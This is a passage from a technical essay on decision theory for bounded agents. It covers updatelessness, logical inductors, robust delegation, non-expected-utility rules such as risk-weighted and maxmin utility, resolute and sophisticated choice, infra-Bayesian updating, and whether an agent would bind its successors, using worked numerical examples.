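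The agent then computes the digit and gets 1. Unlike the result of a coin flip, a digit of π could not have been different, so it is hard even to say what Omega would have done if this one had been 0. Refusing to pay makes the agent's rule unstable, because before the computation it would have wanted to bind itself to pay, but paying means acting on a belief that it now knows to be false.

Acting on very early beliefs can be absurd. Before an agent learned to divide, it might have assigned a probability of ½ to 51 being prime. If it still acted on that belief, it would pay $10 to anyone who would have given it $100 if 51 had been prime. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), Demski describes a similar problem with an ordinary coin. Omega returns the next week and asks for money again over the same toss. The prior still gives each side a probability of ½, so the agent has the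 same reason to pay as before. If Omega came every week, the agent would pay $520 a year because of one toss.

Updateless agents can still learn. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky describes updateless learning as reacting to information as one's past self would have wanted. In the earlier choice between a certain 0.6 and a reward equal to a digit of π, if the agent will be able to compute the digit before it chooses, its early self can adopt the policy of taking the bet if the digit is 1 and the 0.6 otherwise. This policy is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8, compared with 0.6 for always taking the certain reward. But an early self cannot write down a response to every theorem it might prove, and it has to judge any policy by its early beliefs.

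Garrabrant explains why trusting a later self is difficult in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). If an agent knows all of mathematics and only has to observe the world, its first self is as powerful as any later one. The first self can therefore choose a response to each possible observation in advance, and later selves can carry out those choices without further thought. An agent that is still learning mathematics must instead hand control to a more powerful later self that it does not understand. Garrabrant argues that preventing conflict between the two selves requires a single centre of control to guide both. This centre must be simple enough for the early self to follow, and the later self must use its greater power on the centre's behalf. Garrabrant calls this robust delegation and compares it to people trying to direct a more powerful AI system.

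One idea was to get the early beliefs from a universal inductor, which is roughly a logical inductor that has not been shown any theorems. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why those beliefs would already contain too much information. A short program can print the digits of π forever, while a sequence that follows π for a long time and then departs from it takes longer to describe. A powerful universal inductor therefore assigns high probability to the true digits and cannot treat all possible digits as equally likely. *Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether full updatelessness is achievable, partly for similar reasons.

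*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a partial version, in which a logical inductor at an early stage chooses the policy. Because it has not yet computed what others will do, it can still treat their behaviour as correlated with its choice, which gives it a reason to commit. But the early inductor chooses among programs blindly, and a designer would have to decide how early the stage should be, since an inductor that is too early may not have worked out that 51 is divisible by 3, while a later one may already have computed the digit.

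### Revising the early beliefs

An agent might keep its commitments but correct the beliefs it based them on. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), study agents that are initially unaware of some possibilities. When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have had at the start. It then follows the policy that was best under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

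Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Alice faces a driver who predicts her policy and moves first. She gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. She commits to never swerving, expecting him to foresee this and swerve. When he drives straight instead, she considers for the first time that he may be crazy and never swerve. If she should have given this probability *p*, never swerving was worth −10*p* and swerving if he drove straight was worth −1, so she should swerve if *p* is above 1/10.

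A sane opponent who foresees this can drive straight on to give her the idea. Alice then gets −1, although she would have got 0 if she were known to be stubborn. Macé and colleagues also consider a variant that keeps the old policy whenever changing it would allow such exploitation. This variant avoids the trick but crashes into drivers who really are crazy. If *p* is ½, it gets −5 on average, compared with −1 for the fully open-minded agent. They show that an agent cannot always both follow the best policy by the revised prior and avoid exploitation, and they prefer the agent that can be exploited.

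Such an agent might want to make itself closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think it would need at least one of three reasons to do so: open-mindedness takes more computation, it may lead to beliefs or preferences that the agent does not now endorse, or others respond differently to open-minded agents. The third reason seems to apply in Chicken, where Alice would gain by making herself stubborn before she meets a sane predictor.

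Macé and colleagues do not address uncertainty about mathematics. LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the more general aim of letting an agent change some of its probabilities without updating fully on the evidence. Such an agent could correct its early belief about 51 and still treat a remote digit of π as an even chance. But it would need a way to tell which discoveries should change its prior.

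*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* gives a reason to doubt that any general rule could settle when an agent should trust its later self. Letting later choices depend on new information helps an agent respond to its circumstances, but can also let others exploit the agent. The agent has to decide which information to use before it has thought much, and the right choice depends on its prior. Two updateless agents with different priors may therefore make incompatible commitments, as when both drivers in a game of Chicken commit not to swerve. Greater intelligence may not solve this, because the other agents become more intelligent too, just as a Go player that improves finds it easier to beat a person but not to beat a copy of itself.

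A participant in the discussion suggests that an agent should update on everything it computes but not on what it observes. Such an agent would pay Omega after the coin toss but not after computing the digit of π, and would never have a reason to avoid thinking. One objection is that computation and observation may not be sharply distinct. Another is that other agents may still try to gain an advantage by committing before they compute.

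This looks like the most workable of the proposals for a bounded agent, since the agent does not have to preserve its early mistakes about mathematics. But the rule is unstable, because before computing the digit, the agent would gain by building another agent that will pay Omega. It would have to decide whether to do so while it still knew very little.

### When the preference for change vanishes on average

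The 2025 theorems for UDT 1.0 assume that the agent knows how good its later choice will be. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed manuscript on the web, tries to replace this knowledge with learning. It first allows the agent to expect up to ε less from its later choice than from the best response. This error does not grow in the proof, so the agent expects at most ε more from a self-modification than from the best ordinary action. For the courier who fears a miscalculation, ε is 8.8 − 8.62 = 0.18, which is how much she would gain by locking the satnav.

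The agent then faces the same problem repeatedly and learns as a BRIA, which tests advisers and follows those that deliver what they promise. Each adviser recommends an action in one situation and a response in another. Let v be the value of the best such pair, and w_t the value of the pair the agent uses in round t. As the number of rounds T grows,

(1/T) × Σ (v − w_t) → 0.

The manuscript argues that, under further conditions, the agent's average preference for self-modification also approaches zero. This is much weaker than having no such preference, because the courier could strictly prefer to lock her satnav on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the average would still approach zero. If the lock were permanent, acting on the preference once would end the series of choices.

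All versions of the result require a fair environment and self-modifications that each fix only one response. The agent's reward estimates and its probabilities for the facts relevant to the decision must also become accurate on average. The manuscript then gives three ways to complete the proof.

- The first restricts the structure of the problem. The agent's action in one situation must carry no information about its action in the other, and one action must be best whatever the agent does in the other situation. This excludes the game with two buttons. The option with the highest true value must also be an ordinary action, which comes close to assuming what the theorem is meant to prove.
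- The second drops the independence condition and considers only cases where the agent's actual choice is best for every possible response in the other situation. The agent can check this itself, but the best policy overall may lie outside these cases. This version also requires the best option to be an ordinary action.
- The third requires the agent to keep trying every pair of ordinary actions, but less and less often. It needs no special structure in the values of the pairs, but average rewards must stay the same over time. It is not available to an agent that makes the decision only once.

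In the third version, the agent never has to try an irreversible rewrite, because fairness makes an equivalent pair of ordinary actions worth as much as the rewrite. Exploration invalidated the 2018 proof but not this one, because the share of rounds spent exploring goes to zero and the theorem concerns only the average over rounds.

The result also assumes that the agent and its successor share one set of prices. If the successor had its own logical inductor, the proof would have to compare two sets of beliefs. The manuscript suggests that communication between the agents might help.

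Demski drafted the paper with the original UDT theorems in 2024, according to *Understanding Trust Project Update*. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*, Demski (2025) recalls that Garrabrant later proposed improving the theorems by letting instances of UDT communicate. Demski expected some proof along these lines to work and began a second paper, *Communication & Trust*. Communication would help in the game with two buttons, for example, because the agent could leave itself a note to press green.

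MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile from a research mentoring programme, describes another project, on agents that update in the ordinary way. The project uses one logical inductor to represent human progress in science and philosophy and another to represent progress by AI, and studies when one should trust the other. The self-trust theorem does not apply here, because it concerns an inductor's own later prices. A second inductor may have computed more but been given different theorems, so the first would need some other reason to prefer the second's prices to its own.

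## Would an agent that does not maximise expected utility keep its own rule?

Most results about stable rules concern agents that maximise expected utility. A designer who wants a cautious subagent may choose a rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, or one that allows for unknown probabilities. Agents that follow such rules can prefer to bind their successors even if they calculate perfectly and nobody predicts what they will do.

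### Allais's choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of common preferences that expected utility cannot explain together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives a version in dollars. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. They also prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

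Let u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of winning $1 million and $5 million, and let the utility of winning nothing be 0. Someone who maximises expected utility prefers the 10% chance of $5 million only if 0.1u₅ > 0.11u₁. They prefer the certain million only if u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.1u₅, which simplifies to 0.11u₁ > 0.1u₅. No utilities satisfy both conditions.

These preferences violate the independence axiom, under which an agent that prefers lottery A to lottery B also prefers a mixture of A with any third lottery C to the same mixture of B with C. In both of Allais's cases, the person has an 11% chance of facing a choice between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The cases differ only in what the person gets the other 89% of the time, which is nothing in one case and $1 million in the other. By the axiom, this difference should not affect the choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern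 showed in 1944 that an agent whose preferences satisfy independence and three other axioms maximises the expected value of some utility function.

### Two rules for cautious agents

An agent that maximises expected utility can be cautious only by valuing each further gain less than the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting at least one. Under expected utility theory, both must be described as getting less from a second cup than from the first. The theory also has odd consequences for large bets. Matthew Rabin proved that if an agent that maximises expected utility would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 however rich it was, it must also turn down an even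 chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount at all.

Risk-weighted expected utility represents the second drinker's attitude directly. John Quiggin proposed a rule of this type in 1982, and Lara Buchak generalised it in 2013. If the outcomes are x₁, x₂ and so on, from worst to best, the value of a gamble is

u(x₁) + Σ r(probability of getting at least xᵢ) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)),

summed from the second-worst outcome upwards. The agent counts the worst outcome in full, then adds each possible improvement with a weight that depends on its probability. The risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement that comes half the time gets a weight of only a quarter, so the coin toss between no cups and two is worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 cups.

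Maxmin expected utility is for agents that do not know the probabilities. The agent has a set of probability distributions and rates each option by its lowest expected utility under any of them. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989. It fits a well-known case from Daniel Ellsberg, in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. For a prize of $100, most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If the prize has a utility of 1, the lowest expected utilities of these four bets are ⅓, 0, ⅔ and ⅓, so the rule gives the same preferences. These preferences violate the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, because the two pairs of bets differ only in what a yellow ball pays.

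### A risk the builder would reject

Suppose an agent uses risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p². It gets a utility of 1 with probability 0.89. Otherwise, its successor will choose between a sure 1 and a gamble that gives 2 with probability 10/11 and 0 with probability 1/11.

In advance, the plan to take the sure 1 is worth 1. The plan to take the gamble gives at least 1 with probability 0.99 and 2 with probability 0.1, so it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901. The agent therefore prefers the sure plan. If the choice arises and the successor applies the same rule to the remaining outcomes, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so the successor takes it. The agent would give up as much as 0.0099 beforehand to prevent the successor from taking the gamble.

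The ranking changes because the rule weights each outcome by where it falls within the whole gamble. In advance, the gain from 1 to 2 comes only in the best 10% of cases, with a weight of 0.01, and the loss from 1 to 0 comes in the worst 1%, with a weight of 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199. At the later choice, the gain comes in ten cases out of eleven, so its weight is about 0.83, against 0.17 for the loss.

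So this rule is not stable under self-modification, but the agent would not necessarily prefer a successor that maximises expected utility. With the same utilities, such a successor would value the gamble at 20/11, or about 1.82, and take it too, so the agent would gain nothing by installing it.

A successor that always took the sure 1 would solve this problem but fail in a similar one. Suppose the agent gets 0 instead of 1 in the other 89% of cases. The plan to gamble is then worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 and the sure plan 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, so the agent wants its successor to gamble. The successor has the same two options in both problems, so a rule that depends only on those options can't choose correctly in both. The agent needs a successor that sticks to the original plan, or at least knows what the agent would have received in the other 89% of cases.

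### Three kinds of successor

Economists and philosophers distinguish three ways of choosing over time when preferences shift like this. A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now, assumes it will follow through, and starts afresh at the next choice. A sophisticated agent forecasts what it will do later and picks the best plan it can expect to follow. Robert Strotz distinguished these two types in 1956. The usual example of sophistication is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would otherwise steer towards the Sirens. A resolute agent, described by Edward McClennen, picks the best plan and then follows that plan because it has adopted it.

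| Type | What it does in the example | Value in advance | What it must remember | What it must compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to take the sure 1, then gambles | 0.9901 | Nothing | The best plan from each new position |
| Sophisticated | Buys a binding for less than 0.0099, otherwise gambles | 1 minus the price, or 0.9901 | Nothing | All its later choices, working back from the end |
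| Resolute | Takes the sure 1 | 1 | The plan, or what the other branches would have paid | The best plan, at the start |

The naive agent never binds itself, because it wrongly expects to take the sure 1 anyway. It would pass a stability test that offered it a chance to change its rule, but only because it fails to foresee its later choice. The sophisticated agent foresees the problem and can bind itself. If binding reduces its payoff by 0.005, it ends up with 0.995 for certain, while a resolute agent gets 1 without a binding.

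Sophistication can also lead an agent to avoid free information. Suppose it can either choose between the sure 1 and the gamble now, or wait until it knows whether the choice matters. Choosing now can give it a value of 1. If it waits, it will take the gamble, which it now values at 0.9901, so it prefers not to wait. Good's theorem does not cover this agent, which trusts its later beliefs but disagrees with how its later self will act on them.

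For a bounded agent, the main difficulty with sophistication is forecasting what a more powerful successor will choose. Resolute choice avoids the forecast, but a complete plan is usually too long to store. An agent can be resolute with less memory by storing only the probabilities and utilities of the outcomes that are no longer possible, and including them in the calculation at every choice. In the example, the successor would remember "0.89 chance of 1" and compare the two original lotteries, which are worth 1 and 0.9901. In the similar problem, it would remember "0.89 chance of 0" and gamble, again as its builder wanted. With three possible utilities, this record needs at most three numbers, however long the history.

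### Hammond's argument for expected utility

In the 1980s the economist Peter Hammond argued that only expected utility lets an agent behave consistently in every decision tree. A decision tree is a diagram of an agent's choices and the chance events between them, in order. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2025) summarises the argument and extends it to agents that cannot draw the whole tree. The argument's central assumption is that an agent's behaviour depends only on which final results are possible, both in the whole tree and in any remaining part of it. The example shows how independence follows from this assumption.

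1. Treat the later choice as a complete problem. The agent prefers the gamble to the sure 1.
2. In the tree where chance moves first and the agent chooses afterwards, its behaviour therefore leads to the risky lottery overall.
3. In another tree, the agent chooses directly between the two overall lotteries at the start. The possible results are the same, so the agent must again end up with the risky lottery.
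4. The agent must therefore rank the overall lotteries as it ranks the options that remain after the chance event. The 0.89 and the utility of 1 in the other branch could have been any probability and any result, so the agent obeys the independence axiom.

Risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p² breaks step 3, because the agent takes the sure plan when it chooses at the start. Hammond adds a continuity axiom, which excludes agents that rank some goods above others whatever the odds. With this axiom, his argument gives expected utility. The argument also requires every branch to have a positive probability. Otherwise it would make the agent indifferent between all lotteries, because what an agent does on a branch with zero probability cannot affect the overall lottery.

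Earlier versions of the argument also assumed that agents carry out their plans. Hammond points out that the tree argument doesn't need this assumption, because it concerns only what an agent does at each choice it reaches, so there is no earlier plan to contradict. But it therefore excludes resolute agents from the start. The argument seems most useful as a result about successors that remember nothing about the branches they did not take. If a designer can only build successors of that type, maximising expected utility is the rule that gives them no reason to bind one another.

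### Risks already run

Mark Machina rejected the assumption behind step 1 in a 1989 paper. He argued that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility has no reason to treat the rest of a decision tree as a new problem, because its preferences over what remains can depend on the risks it has already taken. In his example, a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child. Her son loses the toss, reminds her that she preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat, and demands another toss. If she considered only what lay ahead, she would have to agree, and would go on tossing forever. She can sensibly refuse because he has already had his chance.

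Machina's agent behaves like the resolute agent that has a record of other branches, and it has no contrary preference to resist when it follows the plan. After the 0.89 chance does not come up, it still prefers the sure 1. An agent that ranks whole lotteries this way from a fixed starting point has no reason to give anything up to bind itself, much as an updateless agent keeps to its earlier policy without being bound.

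The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests thinking of an agent's possible future selves as people among whom it has to share out benefits, with the risk function r determining how much the better-off ones count. This helps explain why people disagree about the question. Before the chance event in the example, there are a hundred such selves, 89 of whom get 1 whatever happens. Afterwards only eleven remain. An agent that reapplies its rule to these eleven is dividing benefits within a different group, so its different answer isn't surprising, whereas Machina's agent keeps counting the 89 who can no longer exist.

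Buchak has defended risk-weighted agents even when they turn down free information. Evidence can mislead, and an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may reasonably give extra weight to the possibility of being misled. That may answer the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't make the rule stable, because the agent still gains by preventing its successor from looking at the information.

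A different reply keeps expected utility and changes the description of the outcomes. Because of regret, getting nothing may be worse after turning down a certain million. In the example, suppose that ending with nothing after passing up the sure 1 has a utility below −9 instead of 0. An agent that maximises expected utility then prefers the sure 1 both in advance and later, so it has no reason to bind itself. Hammond likewise allows the consequences of reaching a point in the tree to include the options available there, and notes that such consequences can reflect the preferences Machina, Gilboa and Schmeidler studied. But this approach risks making the theory trivial, because any policy is the best one for some set of goals. If every difference in history can count as a difference in outcome, Hammond's argument no longer excludes any agent.

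### Trees that stop short

In Hammond's extension, a bounded agent analyses a decision tree much as a chess program analyses a game. The agent cuts off the parts of the tree it cannot analyse and replaces each with an estimate of the expected utility that a complete analysis would have found. It then works backwards as usual, averaging over chance events and taking the highest value at its own choices. It can make the estimates by simulating many partly random continuations and averaging the results, as some chess programs do.

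The agent may also expect its decision tree to grow in ways it cannot describe in advance. Suppose a courier values her planned afternoon at 7, but thinks there is a 10% chance that something she has not modelled will come up, and estimates that her situation would then be worth 4. The afternoon is worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.7. Hammond claims that the earlier argument for expected utility still holds for trees with such cuts and additions. The result does not justify the agent's estimates, and Hammond accepts that full rationality would require justifying them as well.

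The extension shows a practical advantage of expected utility, since an agent that maximises it needs only one number at each cut. A risk-weighted agent needs to know how the outcomes beyond the cut are distributed, because their weights depend on the rest of the lottery. If the agent in the example treated the later gamble as a certain payoff of about 1.65, the risky plan would seem to be worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.65, or about 1.0079, and the agent would prefer it to the sure plan. An agent that always worked this way would be consistent over time, since it would plan the gamble and then take it. But it would be following a different rule, under which the value of a lottery depends on how many stages it has. The same final chances are worth 0.9901 in one stage and 1.0079 in two.

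Hammond recommends that an agent revise its decision tree before every decision, which is hard to combine with sticking to a plan. In 2006 the world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, playing the program Deep Fritz, made a queen move that allowed checkmate on the next move. He said afterwards that he had worked out the line five moves earlier and rechecked it after each move. Hammond interprets this as Kramnik becoming fixed on the plan and failing to update his picture of the game. A resolute successor could make the same mistake if it stored only the plan, but if it stored the payoffs of other branches, it could correct its model of what lay ahead and still count the risks it had already run.

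A designer must also decide how much that record should include. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object that the outcomes in Allais's choices are themselves uncertain, since nobody knows how a life with an extra million will go, and that risk-weighted expected utility may no longer favour the certain million once the calculation includes this uncertainty. Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* (2017) responds to them and to James Joyce on Allais's choices and on Dutch books. The objection means that a successor's choices may depend on whether its record covers one project or the agent's whole existence, including earlier bets unrelated to the present one.

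### When the probabilities are unknown

Maxmin agents can also want to bind their successors, and they may give up far more to do so. Suppose somebody draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn and says whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent gets the prize. If not, the agent bets on red or black. A plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has probability exactly ⅔. A plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, and the probability of that may be as low as ⅓. The agent therefore prefers, in advance, the plan to bet on black.

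Suppose the ball is not yellow, and the agent updates each distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. The probability of red is then between 30/90 = ⅓, if the urn holds 60 black balls, and 1, if it holds none. The probability of black is between 0 and ⅔. The agent compares the lowest values, ⅓ for red and 0 for black, and bets on red. Before learning that the ball was not yellow, it would have given up as much as a third of the prize, in utility, to avoid making this bet.

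In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider described a condition called rectangularity that prevents such reversals. A set of distributions is rectangular if it contains every combination that takes the probabilities of the next observation from one member and the probabilities of what follows each observation from others. The worst case for the whole tree then consists of the worst cases at each step, so working backwards gives the same answer as comparing plans at the start.

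The set of distributions for Ellsberg's urn is not rectangular when the agent first learns whether the ball is yellow. Yellow has probability ⅔ if there are no black balls, and red has probability ⅓ after "not yellow" if there are 60 black balls. Combining the two gives red an overall probability of 1/9, but the agent knows it is ⅓. To make the set rectangular, the agent has to add this distribution and others like it, including one in which all 90 balls are red. It then plans to bet on red and does so, but it is consistent only because it has discarded its knowledge that red has probability ⅓. It now values "black or yellow" at 0 instead of ⅔.

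The loss depends on the order in which the agent learns things. If it first learns whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular and the agent keeps all its information. So a designer would have to know what her subagent will observe, and in what order, before choosing the set. If she does, the subagent takes little computation to run. It needs only one extra minimisation at each chance event and no memory of other branches, and it can use a single number wherever it cuts off the tree.

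### Keeping a record of other branches

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, keeps the original set and changes the update instead. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which they posted under their forum names, Vanessa and Diffractor, motivates the theory with an agent that is simpler than its environment. Such an agent cannot have a hypothesis that correctly describes the whole environment, but it may be able to learn a property of the environment, such as that every other bit it observes is 0. A hypothesis in this theory is therefore a set of possibilities that share a property, and the agent picks the policy with the best worst case.

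In their example of updating, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent doesn't know which of two environments it is in. In the first, it gets 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the true side is worth 1 in the first but only 0.25 in the second, so its worst case is 0.25. Judged by worst case, always saying "tails" is the best policy. But if the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, either answer could earn it 0, so it has no reason to prefer "tails".

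Diffractor and Vanessa correct this by adding a number to each environment, equal to the expected utility from the branches that did not happen. The agent also does not scale the remaining probabilities up to 1. If it would have said "tails" on tails, the other branch contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the first environment and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the second. Saying "heads" now is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in the first and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 in the second. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails", as it would have planned.

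The same update works for Ellsberg's urn. Suppose the urn holds k black balls. After hearing "not yellow", the agent has a record of (60 − k)/90 from the yellow branch. A bet on red is worth 30/90 plus this record, a total of ⅓ at worst. A bet on black is worth k/90 plus the record, a total of ⅔ for every k. The agent bets on black as planned and still knows that a third of the balls are red.

Considering the worst case can also make an agent take predictors into account. Diffractor and Vanessa represent a predictor by a set of environments, one for each policy she might have expected, and give the agent an infinite reward in any environment where it departs from the expected policy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box gets $1,000,000 if the predictor expected that and the infinite reward if she did not, so its worst case is $1,000,000. If it takes both boxes, its worst case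 is $1,000. It therefore takes one box. Diffractor and Vanessa fix some problems with this simple version in later posts. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which they now recommend as an introduction, generalises the usual reinforcement learning concepts to agents that consider the worst case.

The record takes little memory, because it holds only one number for each member of the set. The urn needs two, for the cases with no black balls and with 60. Finding the numbers is harder, because the agent has to estimate what it would have received on branches it will never see, and a bounded agent may have discarded those branches without analysing them. It also has to know what it would have done there. Suppose the agent with the coin would have mistakenly said "heads" after tails. The other branch then contributes 0 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. After heads,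 saying "heads" has a worst case of 0.25 and saying "tails" has a worst case of 0, so the best answer changes from "tails" to "heads". If a designer built one subagent for each side of the coin, each would need to know what the other would say.

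## What rule suits a subagent that will face a long series of bets?

A designer who gives extra weight to bad outcomes may still want a subagent that ignores risk if the subagent will face many independent bets whose results add up. Good and bad luck then largely cancel out. This reasoning can fail when one mistake affects every bet, or when each bet's result changes the size of the next.

### A hundred bets taken together

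Suppose the designer uses risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p², and her utility equals the amount won. A bet wins 2 or loses 1 with equal chance. Taken alone, it is worth −1 + 0.5² × 3 = −0.25 to her, so she refuses it. Three such bets can bring a total of −3, 0, 3 or 6. The total is at least 0 with probability 7/8, at least 3 with probability 1/2 and 6 with probability 1/8, so the three together are worth

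−3 + 3 × (49/64 + 16/64 + 1/64) = +0.09,

and she accepts them.

With r(p) = p², the value of a gamble is the average of the lower of two independent draws from it, which makes longer series easier to evaluate. This works because if one draw reaches a given amount with probability p, both reach it with probability p², which is the weight the rule gives to reaching that amount. For a single bet, the lower draw is 2 only if both draws win, so the value is ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 1 = −0.25, as before.

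A hundred bets bring 50 on average. The lower of two draws averages about 8.5 less, so the series is worth about 41.5 to the designer. For *n* bets, the average gain is 0.5*n* and the shortfall is about 0.85√*n*, so her caution matters less as the series gets longer.

She should therefore tell the subagent to accept every bet rather than none. A plan that stops after a run of wins can be slightly better. With three bets, for example, stopping after two wins raises the value from 0.09 to 0.11. If the subagent applied her own rule to each bet, it would refuse all hundred. Looking ahead wouldn't help, because a sophisticated subagent would foresee that it will refuse the last bet, treat the 99th as the last, refuse that too, and so on back to the start. The instruction "accept any bet with a positive expected gain" avoids this and takes very little computation, because it needs one number for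 each bet and no memory of earlier ones.

### Samuelson's colleague

The economist Paul Samuelson thought that accepting such a series was a mistake. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he described offering some colleagues at lunch a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One declined because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take a hundred such bets. Over a hundred tosses, he would lose money only if he won fewer than 34, which has a probability below one in 2,000.

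Samuelson replied that the probability of a loss is not enough to judge the series by, because the possible loss grows to $10,000. He proved that if a person who maximises expected utility would refuse a bet at every level of wealth within some range, they should also refuse any series of such bets that keeps their wealth within that range. Whatever the results of the first 99 tosses, the hundredth lowers expected utility, so the person should refuse it. The 99th toss is then the last, so they should refuse that too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier toss, back to the first.

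The sophisticated subagent reasons this way, but the designer need not, because she does not maximise expected utility. She values the hundredth bet by how it changes the whole distribution of totals. The bet is worth −0.25 on its own, but adding it to the other 99 raises the value of the series by about 0.46.

Rabin's result about small and large bets shows that refusing at every level of wealth is a strong condition, even for people who maximise expected utility. The colleague may not have met it. Suppose he counted losses from his present wealth two and a half times as heavily as gains. In units of $100, one bet is then worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 2.5 = −0.25 to him, and two are worth ¼ × 4 + ½ × 1 − ¼ × 5 = +0.25. The theorem would not apply to him, because he would accept a single bet once he was $200 ahead.

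Samuelson warned in a footnote against extending his theorem to such cases. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, reports that Stephen Ross and others later gave examples of expected utility maximisers who would refuse a single bet but accept many of them together.

Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. A smooth utility function is almost straight over such small amounts, so anyone who maximises one, including the person in Samuelson's theorem, will accept a favourable bet if it is small enough. The risk-weighted designer still refuses a single bet made a hundred times smaller, because its value only changes from −0.25 to −0.0025. She needs more bets before she will accept.

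### Armstrong's aggregation argument

Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, generalises the designer's case. He keeps von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms, takes a utility function as given, and replaces independence with two weaker conditions. The first is that the agent never prefers a gamble to receiving the gamble's average for certain. The second limits the agent's aversion to gambles with a small standard deviation, meaning that their results typically fall close to the average. For every ε above zero, there must be a δ above zero such that the agent prefers any gamble with a positive average μ and a standard deviation below δμ to a certain (1 − ε)μ.

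Suppose such an agent will be offered *n* independent bets, each with average β and a standard deviation below K.

1. If it accepts them all, the average total is *n*β and the standard deviation is below K√*n*.
2. When *n* is large enough, K√*n* is less than δ*n*β, so the agent values the whole series at more than (1 − ε)*n*β.
3. If it refused more than a share ε of the bets, the average total would be at most (1 − ε)*n*β. Because the agent does not love risk, it would value this total at no more than its average.
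4. It must therefore accept more than a share 1 − ε of the bets.

A similar result holds for bets with different averages, as long as every average is above some fixed positive number. Armstrong writes that expected utility "sneaks in via aggregation". The designer with r(p) = p² meets both conditions. She values a hundred bets at 83% of their average total and a thousand at about 95%.

This is a good argument for designing a subagent to maximise expected utility, even if the designer doesn't accept the independence axiom, as long as she judges the series as a whole. It doesn't apply to one-off choices, so a person who will face Allais's lotteries only once can keep the usual preferences. It also requires known probabilities and independent bets, and a bounded agent may have neither.

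### A mistake that affects every bet

Suppose the designer worked out the chance of winning from a long calculation and thinks there is a 35% chance that she made a mistake. If she did, the true chance of winning is 1/5 on every bet instead of 1/2. (The figures that follow are an illustration calculated from the risk-weighting formula, not a published result.)

With a sound calculation, the average gain is 0.5 a bet. With a faulty one, it is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4. Overall, the expected gain is still positive:

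0.65 × 0.5 − 0.35 × 0.4 = +0.185 a bet.

An agent that maximises expected gain accepts the series. The risk-weighted designer rejects it, however long it is. Over many bets, luck averages out and the gain per bet comes close to either 0.5 or −0.4, depending on the calculation. The rule gives the better case a weight of only 0.65², so each bet in a very long series is worth

−0.4 + 0.65² × 0.9 = −0.02.

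In shorter series, ordinary luck makes it worse. A hundred bets have an expected gain of 18.5 but are worth about −6.4 to her.

Armstrong's theorem doesn't apply because the bets share a source of error, so they are not independent. The standard deviation of the total grows in proportion to *n*, as does its average, so their ratio never becomes small. If each bet had its own calculation, with a separate 35% chance of a mistake, the errors would average out and thirty bets would be worth about +1. With a shared calculation, the designer accepts a long enough series only if the chance of a mistake is below one third, while an agent that maximises expected gain accepts it whenever that chance is below five ninths.

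Shared errors are probably common in subagents, since a designer usually writes one program, with one model of the world, to make all of a subagent's decisions. Copies of that program would share the error too. Checking the calculation may therefore justify a lot of computation, because one check applies to every bet.

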